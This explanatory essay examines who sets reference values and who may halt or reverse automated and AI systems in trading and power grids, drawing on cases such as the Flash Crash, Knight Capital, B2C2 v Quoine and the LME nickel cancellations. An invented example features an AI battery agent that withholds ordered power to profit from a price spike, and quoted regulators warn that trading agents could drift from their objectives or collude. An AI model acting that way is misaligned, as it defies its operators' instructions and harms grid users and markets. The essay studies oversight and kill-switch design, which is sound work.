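# Who Decides What Counts as a Deviation, and Who May Intervene, in AI Systems That Act on Markets or Critical Infrastructure

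## What is a deviation, and what does it take to intervene?

Computer programs place orders on stock exchanges, set the output of power plants and keep pressure steady in gas and water networks. Much of this happens faster than people can follow, so people supervise it by setting targets and limits in advance, watching for trouble and stepping in when something looks wrong. AI has begun to take over parts of this work. Some of these AI systems are agentic, meaning that they plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. Someone has to decide what behavior counts as wrong and someone has to have the power to stop it, and these are often different people with different interests in the outcome.

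### The feedback loop

The vocabulary of deviation comes from control engineering, where the basic device is the feedback loop. In a room thermostat, for example, someone sets the reference value, *r*, to 20 degrees, and a sensor gives a measurement, *y*, of 18. The thermostat is the controller. It calculates the error, *e* = *r* − *y*, which is 2 degrees, and switches on the heater as the corrective action. The sensor then measures the warmer air, and the cycle repeats to bring *e* back toward zero.

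A thermostat that responded to every error would keep switching the heater on and off. Designers therefore set a tolerance band around the reference value, say half a degree on either side. The controller acts only when the size of the error exceeds *b*, the distance from the reference value to the edge of the band.

Delay makes the loop harder to control. Suppose the heater warms the room by one degree every five minutes and the sensor lags ten minutes behind the air. By the time the sensor reads 20, the room is at 22. The heater turns off too late, then turns on too late once the room cools, so the temperature swings around the target. A more powerful heater makes the swings wider. Good controllers ease off before the error reaches zero. People who supervise machines face the same difficulty. A supervisor who sees a problem ten minutes late is correcting a situation that no longer exists,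 and the correction can itself do damage.

A deviation is a difference between what a system does and what it should do that is large enough to call for a response. People have to decide what the system should do and how large a difference calls for a response, because a sensor can't determine either. In a heating system, for example, someone has to choose the target temperature, such as 20 degrees, and the tolerance, such as half a degree.

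### Working as specified and still wrong

In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Its software kept the braking systems locked until it registered a landing, which it did by checking for a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The plane came down in a crosswind, one side first, on a runway so wet that the wheels skimmed over the water. The reverse thrusters stayed locked for nine seconds, until the plane was more than halfway down the runway. Two people died. The safety engineer John Thomas (2018) points out in lecture slides on the crash that the software had operated exactly as designed. Airbus therefore changed the software's specification, lowering the weight threshold from 6.3 tons to 2.

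*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a less grim case from the coast of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The devices worked as designed, but this meant they disabled rental cars travelling on ferries with their engines off, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

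Their handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that arise from interactions between parts even when each part meets its own requirements. It treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller has to keep the whole system within certain constraints. The controller may be a valve, a piece of software, an insurer, a regulator or a court. Their example is air traffic control. Left alone, every airline might choose to land at Heathrow at five in the afternoon, so controllers keep the planes apart and accept that some will fly a worse route than their airlines would like.

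An STPA analysis begins with a list of losses, meaning outcomes that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the same first step to the most advanced AI models. Management, regulators or customers may draw up the list, and the rest of the analysis follows from it. If a ferry company had helped write the requirements for the anti-theft device, it would surely have added one of its own.

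Other guidance starts from the required behavior and covers how a system might depart from it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1 Identifying potential deviation from required behaviour* (2021), written at the University of York for robots and autonomous systems, sorts deviations by where they arise: in sensing, understanding, deciding, acting or the supporting infrastructure. It recommends standard methods such as HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), a structured search through the ways a process could stray from its design. Leveson and Thomas warn against starting this way, because an analyst who searches for departures from the specification has already assumed that the specification is right. Both accidents above support their objection. The York categories are still useful once people have settled what the system should do, because a fault in a sensor needs a different repair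 from a fault in a decision.

With AI agents, settling the reference value is the difficult part. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) describes autonomous systems as pursuing objectives that people can define only partly or implicitly. A person driving from York to London fills in hundreds of unstated details, and the builder of a self-driving car leaves those details to the machine. So for many of an agent's choices, nobody has written down a reference value. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *3.1.3 Identifying deciding deviations*, which covers faults in a machine's decisions, has no practical guidance beyond the words "To be determined."

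### A battery and its observers

A large battery connected to the power grid can make money in at least two ways. It can buy electricity when the price is low and sell when it is high, and it can be paid to help hold the grid's frequency steady by responding to signals within seconds. Penn Climate's *Optimizing Battery Storage Participation in PJM Markets* summarizes a study of the PJM market in the eastern United States in which the frequency service brought in most of the revenue. Both jobs suit software, and Energy-Storage.news' *Ascend Analytics on combining AI trading with human insight* (2026) profiles a company that already uses AI forecasts and "bid optimisation agents" to raise the profits of grid batteries.

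Suppose such an agent runs a 100-megawatt battery. A software company, the developer, built the agent. An energy company, the operator, owns the battery and has the agent control charging, discharging and bidding. A separate body, the grid operator, keeps supply and demand in balance and can give instructions to everyone connected to the network. In this example it also runs the market, as an exchange does in share trading. A market regulator polices manipulation. The public uses and pays for the electricity but sees almost none of the data.

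All the numbers in this example are invented. The grid operator has instructed the battery to deliver 60 megawatts for the five minutes from 18:00, at $100 per megawatt-hour. The agent forecasts a much higher price in the next five minutes, so it delivers only 24 megawatts and holds back the other 36, which over five minutes comes to 3 megawatt-hours. The price then jumps to $600, and the agent sells the energy it kept for $1,800 instead of $300.

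| Observer | Reference value | Tolerance band | Measurement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The evening's profit forecast | A shortfall of up to $2,000 | $1,500 more than an immediate sale would have earned | Normal |
| Grid operator | 60 megawatts | 6 megawatts either way | 24 megawatts, an error of 36 | Deviation |
| Regulator | Sellers do not withhold power to raise the price | Cuts of up to 20 megawatts before a price jump | A cut of 36 megawatts, then a sale at six times the price | Suspicious |

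The grid operator can identify a deviation from a meter reading alone, because it only needs to know that 36 megawatts are missing and that another plant must supply them at once. The regulator has a harder task because it needs to know why they are missing. The agent may have predicted a price rise that was coming anyway, or the price may have risen because the battery held back. The meter reading is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the regulator would need the agent's forecasts and logs, which the agent's developer and operator hold.

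The same shortfall could also have an innocent cause at any of the places on York's list. A faulty sensor might have overstated the battery's charge, the agent might have misread the instruction, the power electronics might have failed, or a communications link might have dropped. In each case, the grid operator would record an error of 36 megawatts.

Even the operator's verdict is less certain than it appears in the table. On 21 June 2026, the wholesale price in South Australia twice hit its legal ceiling of AU$20,300 per megawatt-hour in a single evening. Some of the state's 15 grid-scale batteries earned a great deal, while others were charging, and so buying power at the ceiling price. Sahand Karimi, head of the battery-trading firm OptiGrid, said of that night, "Some decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time" (Energy-Storage.news, *OptiGrid wins AMPYR Australia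 battery storage optimisation deal after digital twin benchmarking*). One expensive purchase may result from a fault in the agent or from bad luck with a sound strategy. An owner who judges the agent by one evening's profit will sometimes shut down a system that was working well.

Clashes like the one between the operator and the grid operator also occur in practice. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) sends instructions to generators every five minutes and, as Modo Energy's *Australia* explains, declares a unit "non-conforming" when its output deviates by more than a set threshold. AEMO must make this declaration when a unit fails to comply, under the rules cited in its *Post event dispatch conformance policy*.

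### Ways to intervene

An intervention is any act that limits, overrides, pauses, shuts down or reverses what a system is doing or has done. A limit narrows the agent's choices but leaves it in charge, such as by capping the battery's output at 50 megawatts. An override replaces the agent's decision with someone else's, as when the grid operator orders 60 megawatts regardless of what the agent had planned.

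AEMO, the grid operator, has overridden the schedule of the 250-megawatt Torrens Island battery in South Australia. In November 2025, demand on the grid fell so low that AEMO took control of the battery's schedule on three days. On two of them the battery missed the cheapest hour for charging, which cost AU$5,354 and AU$3,876, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations*. A further order on 9 March ran from 07:00 until AEMO cancelled it at 14:00, according to Energy-Storage.news' *AGL's Torrens Island BESS in South Australia*. The battery was working properly on all of these days. Its owner wants it to charge at the cheapest hour, but AEMO intervened because the grid needed something else.

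A pause temporarily stops new actions. The agent might place no bids for ten minutes, but its existing bids stay live unless somebody withdraws them. A kill switch goes further and immediately stops a system or cancels all its open orders.

Shutting a system down can mean several things. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) separates hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorizations, from soft stops, which take away its permissions or its access to tools. Standards for industrial machinery distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled halt first. The choice matters because a shutdown should end in a safe state, a condition in which the halted system and whatever it controls can remain without causing harm. Zero output might not be a safe state for the battery at 18:03, because the grid is already short by 36 megawatts and an abrupt shutdown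 would take away the 24 megawatts that the battery is still delivering.

Reversal is the least effective form of intervention. A trade can be cancelled or a repayment ordered, but nobody can take back electricity that a household has used. Even for purely financial transactions, Perez describes unwinding a completed trade as slow, costly and incomplete.

Lawmakers have started to write measures like these into bills. According to the trade site Allwork.Space, a proposed federal "kill switch" law in the United States would require AI developers to be able to throttle a model's capabilities, end a user's access, suspend risky uses or shut the system down.

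### Perez's four questions

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that talk of kill switches treats stopping as an engineering problem when most of the difficulty is institutional. Any arrangement for stopping a system has to answer four questions:

1. What can technically be stopped, at what point, how quickly and with what side effects? Perez's term is technical affordances.
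2. Who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection? This is interruption authority.
3. What evidence or signal is enough to justify a stop? This is the trigger.
4. Whose knowledge counts when someone starts, checks or contests a stop? This is standing.

Anyone who sees a person in trouble on an escalator may press a button to stop it, and doing so takes no expertise. In a chemical plant, the running process holds heat and pressure in check, so a sudden halt can cause the release that the operators fear. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, at thresholds that technical standards set in advance. On a railway, a passenger can raise the alarm, but drivers and controllers have to verify it and allow for the other trains on the line.

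A person can have standing to call for an intervention without the authority to order it. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, but the power to order one belongs to the qualified operator in charge of the unit.

Perez finds that the answers for agentic AI are scattered across several parties. The developer, the operator and whoever runs the underlying infrastructure can each stop only part of the system. The party with legal authority may lack the technical means to intervene, the party that sees the danger may have neither, and the party that profits from continued operation has little reason to act.

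The imagined battery fits this description closely. The developer can cut off the agent's access to its model, but the battery would then keep running on its last instruction. The operator can disconnect the battery but is pleased with the evening's results. The grid operator's meter readings give it a clear reason to intervene, and it has the authority to override, but it cannot inspect the agent to learn whether the same thing will happen again at 18:10. The regulator could demand the logs, though probably not before the evening is over. A resident whose lights flicker may be the first person to notice a problem, but has no obvious way to report it to anyone who could act.

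Perez's scheme has no separate question about who sets the reference value. This matters little for an escalator, where everyone agrees that a trapped rider is an emergency. It matters more for the battery, because its operator measures profit while the grid operator measures megawatts. The two could share every meter reading and log and still disagree about whether there was anything to stop.

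## Who may halt a trading algorithm, and who may cancel its trades?

Stock and futures exchanges have handled automated trading for decades, and their rules settle in advance much of what the battery's owner and the grid operator would argue about afterward without such rules. Several parties can stop an algorithm's trading: the firm that runs it, the broker that carries its orders, the exchange, all the exchanges acting together, and the regulator. The exchange sees only orders and prices, so it has to act on cruder signals than the firm, which knows what its algorithm was meant to do.

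Cancelling a completed trade is harder than halting, because the trade has two parties and cancelling it takes something away from one of them.

### Limits inside the firm

Most traders reach a US stock exchange through a broker. Until 2010, some brokers let clients send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name without checking them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this with Rule 15c3-5. Brokers must now have controls that block an order from reaching the exchange if it would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, or if it appears to be a mistake.

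Suppose a broker limits a trading firm to $50 million of exposure. The firm's algorithm has used $48 million and sends an order for another $3 million. The broker's system rejects the order, regardless of why the algorithm sent it.

The SEC's rule also requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A client who thinks the limit is too tight can ask for a higher one but can't change it. The SEC requires an "appropriate" threshold but leaves the broker to decide what that is, and the broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. A broker has an incentive to set a high limit because it earns more when its clients trade more, but it also has to cover any trades they can't pay for.

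European rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known in the industry as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK has kept a version of it. Firms must block orders priced too far from the market, cap the size of any single order and limit how many messages they send to an exchange. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A trader may send an order that the controls have blocked only if the firm's risk staff check it and a designated person approves it, and the approval covers only that trade.

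RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, which it calls "kill functionality". The firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. A large firm may run separate systems for shares, bonds and derivatives. When asked whether such a firm needs a single kill switch for all of them, the European Securities and Markets Authority, or ESMA (2017), answered that it does not, as long as it can cancel its orders immediately.

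The firm chooses what triggers a halt. ESMA gives the example of an algorithm that is "not behaving as expected", and the expectations are the firm's own. This works for a fault that costs the firm money, but less well for an algorithm that is making money in a way that harms others, because the people who can halt it have no reason to be surprised or alarmed.

The switch also does not undo trades that have already gone through. A firm that has mistakenly bought a billion dollars of shares still owns them after using the switch.

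### The exchange's price bands

As adopted in 2016, the companion regulation for EU exchanges, RTS 7, requires them to have their own kill switch. They can use it to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks for help because its own systems have failed, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or when the exchange or a regulator has already suspended the member. An exchange can therefore stop a firm that wants to continue, but only for a reason it can find in its own records.

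Most interventions by exchanges respond to the price rather than single out a firm. In the United States the main mechanism is "limit up-limit down", a plan that the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, wrote after the Flash Crash of 2010. The SEC approved it in 2012.

Take the stock of a large company that has been trading at around $40 through the middle of the day. The reference price is the average of its trades over the previous five minutes, here exactly $40.00. For most large companies the band is 5 percent on either side:

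- lower limit: $40.00 × 0.95 = $38.00
- upper limit: $40.00 × 1.05 = $42.00

No US exchange may execute a trade in the stock outside those limits. Now suppose a faulty algorithm begins to sell.

| Time | Market | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | Sellers offer shares at $40.00 | Normal trading |
| 11:00:20 | The lowest offer reaches $38.00 | A 15-second "limit state" begins. Trades at $38.00 can go ahead, but none below it |
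| 11:00:35 | Offers at $38.00 remain unsold | The exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which binds every other exchange |
| 11:05:35 | Buyers and sellers have entered new orders | The listing exchange reopens trading with an auction, whose price becomes the new reference price |

If buyers had taken all the shares on offer at $38.00 within the 15 seconds, or if the sellers had withdrawn them, trading would have continued without a pause. The 15 seconds give other traders time to buy if they think $38.00 is a bargain. If they do, the fall was probably somebody's mistake, but if nobody wants the stock, there may be real bad news, and the five-minute pause gives people time to find out.

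The reference price changes during the day only when the five-minute average has moved at least 1 percent from it. An average of $39.70 would leave the band unchanged, but an average of $39.50 would lower the reference price and bring the lower limit down to about $37.53. The band therefore restricts sudden moves but not gradual ones. A stock that lost 1 percent every five minutes would be down more than 11 percent after an hour without touching its lower limit.

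Nobody in this sequence has to judge whether the algorithm is faulty, and the band would stop a well-founded sale in the same way. The plan allows for human judgment in one case, when the best bid falls below the lower limit while the lowest asking price stays above it, so that the stock hardly trades but no limit state begins. The listing exchange may then declare a pause if it thinks trading has departed from the stock's normal characteristics, and its staff decide what counts as normal.

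### The whole market, and the regulator

Circuit breakers for the whole US stock market use a different reference value, the previous day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The exchanges' rules set thresholds at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent. If the index closed at 6,000 the previous day, the thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

If the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent before 3:25 p.m., trading in all U.S. stocks stops for 15 minutes. A 20 percent fall at any time ends trading for the day. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the index fell past the 7 percent threshold on four days. Economists still disagree about whether getting close to a threshold speeds up selling.

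As with the price bands, the exchanges wrote the thresholds and the SEC approved them in advance. The SEC can also intervene directly by suspending trading in a single stock for up to ten business days or, if the president does not object, closing an entire exchange for up to 90 days. These powers suit suspected fraud or a national emergency, but a runaway algorithm will usually have made its trades before the commissioners can meet. In fast markets, the SEC has most of its influence before an incident, when it approves limits written by others, and afterward, when it punishes firms whose limits failed.

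### Sixty percent

On 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down about 4 percent, fell another 5 or 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, traced the start of this "Flash Crash" to one large investor, who had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion.

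The investor had set the algorithm to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, and the algorithm sold faster in response. Like the braking software in Warsaw, it did what its specification required. The futures stopped falling after an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in them for five seconds.

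So many traders had withdrawn from individual stocks that some orders could be filled only at placeholder prices, which firms post without expecting to trade at them. Some shares in well-known companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices more than 60 percent away from their values moments before.

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60 percent or more away from the last price before 2:40. Their rules allowed them to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades but didn't fix a percentage for a day like this one, so they chose the figure after they knew what had happened.

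The choice moved a lot of money. Suppose a stock had stood at $50 before the crash. A trader who bought at $21 (58 percent down) kept the shares and could sell them minutes later for more than double, while the exchange cancelled the purchase of a trader who bought at $19 (62 percent down). If the second trader had already resold the shares at $48, the exchange let that sale stand, and the trader had to buy shares at the recovered price to deliver to the buyer.

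The SEC and the CFTC pointed out in their report that traders who fear such an outcome have a reason to stay away when prices are falling, which is when the market most needs buyers. By then the exchanges had already adopted fixed percentages that depend on the stock's price and the number of stocks an incident affects. The threshold is 30 percent for an incident that affects 20 or more stocks.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

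The fixed line was first seriously tested on 1 August 2012. Knight Capital, then one of the largest brokers of US shares, had written new software for a program that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that morning. A technician copied the new code onto seven of Knight's servers but mistakenly left out the eighth, where orders for the new program triggered an old function that Knight had stopped using years before.

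The old function broke large orders into small ones and sent them out until the large order was filled. Knight had since moved the code that counted the filled shares, so the function kept sending orders after the large order was filled. According to the SEC's order against the firm, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with several billion dollars in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

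Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that referred to the problem, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. When engineers tried to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to malfunction as well.

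The exchange applied its rules as written. It cancelled trades in six stocks whose prices had moved by 30 percent or more and let the rest stand. Knight's counterparties in those remaining trades had sold at ordinary prices to what looked like an eager buyer, and they kept the proceeds. Knight needed a rescue by outside investors within days and merged with a competitor the following year.

In October 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million, far less than the firm's trading loss, in its first case under Rule 15c3-5. In the SEC's view, Knight lacked controls that would have blocked the orders and adequate procedures for testing new code and responding to incidents. A limit on repeated executions, like the one RTS 6 now requires, would probably have stopped the old function within seconds.

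Knight's case is a good argument for setting the threshold for cancelling trades in advance. Without a fixed percentage, a desperate and well-connected firm would have had a strong reason to press for a generous one, at the expense of thousands of traders who had made no mistake. But under a fixed rule, a software error can destroy a company.

### What did the programmer know?

The exchanges in 2010 and 2012 had rules allowing them to cancel trades. Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cancelled trades without such a rule, and the dispute produced the leading judgments on contracts that computers make with each other.

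B2C2, a trading firm, ran a program on Quoine's platform that continuously offered to buy and sell bitcoin and ether. On 19 April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut off the exchange's own trading program from outside prices, and orders on the platform dwindled. B2C2's program no longer had enough data to calculate a price, so it used a fallback its programmer had set in advance of 10 bitcoin for each ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

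Some of Quoine's other customers had been trading with borrowed money. The thin market made their positions look unsafe, so the platform automatically closed them by buying ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In a handful of trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for some 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the going rate of 0.04 bitcoin per ether. No person on either side had chosen these trades. Quoine's staff noticed them the next day and reversed them.

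B2C2 sued the exchange Quoine for cancelling its trades. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine pointed to a separate risk notice on its website that let it cancel trades at aberrant prices, but the judges held that the notice was not part of the contract. That left Quoine to argue that the trades had been void from the start because the customers on the other side had made a mistake.

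Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, a person who misunderstands a contract can sometimes escape it if the other party knew of the misunderstanding. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial court, the Singapore International Commercial Court, had to apply this doctrine to trades between two computers. According to a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley, the court accepted that the customers honestly believed the platform had safeguards against such prices. It then asked whether B2C2 had known of this belief. Since B2C2's program could not know anything, the court considered what the person who wrote it had known.

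This approach depended on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so the programmer has in a sense already decided what the program will do. B2C2's programmer had chosen 10 bitcoin as a safe price for when the program had to trade without market data. The judge found that the programmer had not chosen it to exploit other people's errors, and B2C2 won.

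Quoine appealed, but in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal again held the exchange liable. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) records that the majority included the chief justice of Singapore and a former chief justice of Australia. The majority thought the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of their contracts. In Quoine's favour, the court overturned a finding that the exchange had held B2C2's coins on trust.

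The majority of the Court of Appeal, like the trial judge, focused on the programmer. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, a court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether the programmer acted to take advantage of it. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer thought when writing the software, but the majority would count anything learned up to the moment of the trade. A firm that discovers in March that its program profits from other people's errors, and leaves it running, can't defend later trades by showing that it didn't know this in January.

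Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. Mance preferred to ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, because Mance thought it artificial to search for knowledge in the mind of someone who had written the code beforehand and was not watching when it traded. In Mance's view, any honest and reasonable trader would have realized at once that a price 250 times the market rate came from a serious malfunction. Mance would have let the reversal stand, and B2C2 would have lost its windfall.

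The two sides disagreed about what Perez calls standing, meaning whose knowledge counts. The majority's answer gives traders certainty, because a filled order stays filled unless somebody has behaved badly. An exchange that wants the power to cancel trades can write it into its terms. Mance's answer fits common sense better in this case, because a price 250 times too high is plainly a malfunction. But it would be harder to apply to smaller errors, since traders could argue at length over whether a price 20 percent too high is also a malfunction.

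Neither answer transfers easily to a system that learns its own strategy. The trial judge limited the ruling to deterministic programs and left open how the law should treat a computer that might be said to have a mind of its own. If B2C2's program had arrived at the price of 10 through training, its programmer might have had no view about that price. Under the majority's test, the firm would usually keep the windfall because nobody had thought about the price. Mance's test would work as before, because it depends on the trade, not on how the program came to make it.

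### The nickel cancellations

Unlike Quoine, the London Metal Exchange (LME) had a rule that let it cancel trades. In the early hours of 8 March 2022 the price of nickel more than doubled and passed $100,000 a tonne. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had alarmed the market, and a large Chinese producer that had bet on lower prices was facing enormous losses. The LME suspended trading at 8:15 that morning and then cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

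The buyers and sellers had meant to trade at those prices; nobody had pressed a wrong key, and no software had failed. The exchange argued that the market as a whole had become disorderly, so prices no longer reflected the metal's value. If the trades had stood, the exchange's clearing house would have had to demand almost $20 billion in extra collateral from members, and several of them might have defaulted.

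Elliott and Jane Street, two trading firms that lost profits when the LME cancelled their trades, asked the English High Court to declare the cancellation unlawful and claimed about $456 million and $15 million respectively. The court dismissed both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The LME's rulebook allowed it to cancel trades where it considered this appropriate, and the judges interpreted that power to cover genuine trades in a disorderly market. They also held that the exchange had no duty to consult the affected traders first.

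The London Metal Exchange (LME) could lawfully cancel billions of dollars' worth of deliberate trades, while the exchange Quoine was liable in Singapore for reversing a few that no human had intended. The outcomes differed mainly because LME traders had accepted in advance that the exchange might cancel their trades, whereas Quoine had told its customers that filled orders were final.

The LME had the legal authority to make this decision, but that didn't make it a good one. In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, fined the LME £9.2 million over its conduct that night. Only junior staff were on duty in the early hours, and they hadn't been trained to recognize a disorderly market. As prices climbed, they suspended the exchange's price bands, which made the rise steeper. Suspending this milder control was part of the reason the LME then had to use its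 most drastic power.

A third approach depends on what the system's user could have expected and what the other party knew, rather than on a decision by the exchange or the programmer. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) completed in 2024 for countries to adopt if they wish, generally treats an automated system's actions as those of the person using it. But when the user could not reasonably have expected an action, the other party may not rely on it if that party knew this or could reasonably have been expected to know.

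Under this provision the customers in Singapore would have had a better case. They could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price, and they would not have had to show a mistake about the contract's terms. The dispute would have been about what B2C2 should have known, and when. A judge could still decide that by considering what the programmer knew before the trade, as the majority did, or what a sensible trader would have thought on seeing the result, as Mance did. The provision also applies only between the two parties to a contract, so it would give a customer grounds to refuse a trade but would not authorize an exchange to cancel one on its own initiative.

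### Proposals in 2026

Regulators have begun to ask whether these layers will still work once AI agents devise the trades. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's accusation that the Bank was waiting to see what happened (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations and working with authorities abroad to understand how AI agents might affect trading.

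Breeden (2026) went further in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers on 30 June. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in the same way to the same event could all sell at once. Their objectives might also drift away from what their owners or the public wanted. Breeden therefore asked whether markets needed new guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

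The Bank is treating this as a research question and has not proposed a rule. It is experimenting with simulated markets, together with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The same work could test whether developers can build public aims into an agent's objectives, in which case the firm would no longer set the reference value alone. Breeden also doubted that a human could realistically approve everything an agent does.

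The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could amplify volatility, threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, and even collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In its assessment that month, the committee considered what happens when many agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

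Existing circuit breakers respond to price alone and halt trading for everyone, but a market-wide switch that stopped only AI agents would need some way to identify their orders. RTS 6 partly provides this by requiring firms to be able to trace each order to the algorithm responsible and to the trader, desk or client behind it. But if ten firms built differently named agents on one developer's model, their records might not show that the agents shared it. Halting the agents could also remove many of the market's buyers while prices were falling.

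In the United States, the question went to the CFTC. Its chairman, Michael Selig, indicated in May that the agency might write rules on how exchanges and other regulated firms use AI (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). In September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public forums, the first of which, on 28 October, was on "artificial intelligence and agentic finance". One of that forum's two sessions dealt with agents that carry out transactions for others, and with which of the agency's requirements might apply to them. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) noted beforehand that the agenda proposed no new rule.

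Selig's remarks at the forum focused more on identity than on kill switches. Selig gave the example of a household appliance that earns rewards on a holding of ether, a cryptocurrency, and spends them on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that Selig used this example to ask whether the agent's developer has to register with the agency, who is responsible for what the agent does, and how a regulator would find the customer behind its trades. Current rules assume that regulators can identify every market participant and its role. Rule 15c3-5 rests on a similar assumption, because a broker can set a credit limit only for a client it knows.

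## Who sets the limits and gives the orders in power grids and other infrastructure?

A power grid cannot be paused for five minutes while people find out what went wrong, as trading on an exchange can, because the supply of electricity has to match demand at every moment. Much of the emergency response is therefore automatic, and people control it mostly in advance, by choosing the limits at which equipment acts.

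### Frequency and voltage

Alternating current runs at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz, in North American grids and at 50 hertz in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, it rises. The frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, so the loss of a power plant in Arizona shows up within seconds on a meter in Vancouver. Voltage varies locally and can be too high in one province and normal in the next.

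In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, sets the limits in its standards. These were voluntary until the US Congress made them mandatory after a 2003 blackout cut off power to about 50 million people. The companies that must follow the standards, such as utilities and plant owners, vote on NERC's drafts along with other interested parties, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the results or sends them back.

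Several kinds of organization apply these standards. A reliability coordinator oversees a wide region, such as most of the western United States. Within that region, balancing authorities match supply to demand, transmission operators run the high-voltage lines, and generator operators run the power plants. One organization may hold several of these roles. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), for example, is the balancing authority for most of California and also runs a reliability coordinator.

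Each balancing authority calculates its own deviation with a formula called area control error (ACE). Without some small corrections, it is:

ACE = (*A* − *S*) − 10*B*(*f* − 60)

Here *A* is the power the area is exporting, *S* is the power it scheduled to export, and *f* is the frequency. *B*, a negative number, is how much the area should help when the frequency changes, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. Suppose an area scheduled exports of 500 megawatts but is exporting 450, the frequency is 59.98 hertz, and *B* is −100. Its error is −50 − 20, or −70 megawatts. The area is 50 megawatts short of its schedule and should supply another 20 to help restore the shared frequency. NERC also sets a limit on this error. The limit tightens as the frequency moves away from 60 hertz, and a balancing authority may exceed it for no more than 30 minutes in a row.

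The transmission operator gives each large plant a voltage schedule, which may be a target with a tolerance band around it. The plant has to keep to the schedule or report that it can't.

### The first seconds

When lightning or smoke causes a short circuit on a power line, protective relays detect the fault and disconnect the line, typically within a tenth of a second. If a large plant fails, the frequency falls and other plants automatically raise their output within seconds. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency below 60 hertz. The balancing authority then normally has 15 minutes to recover by calling on its reserves, which must be large enough to replace the biggest single loss it expects.

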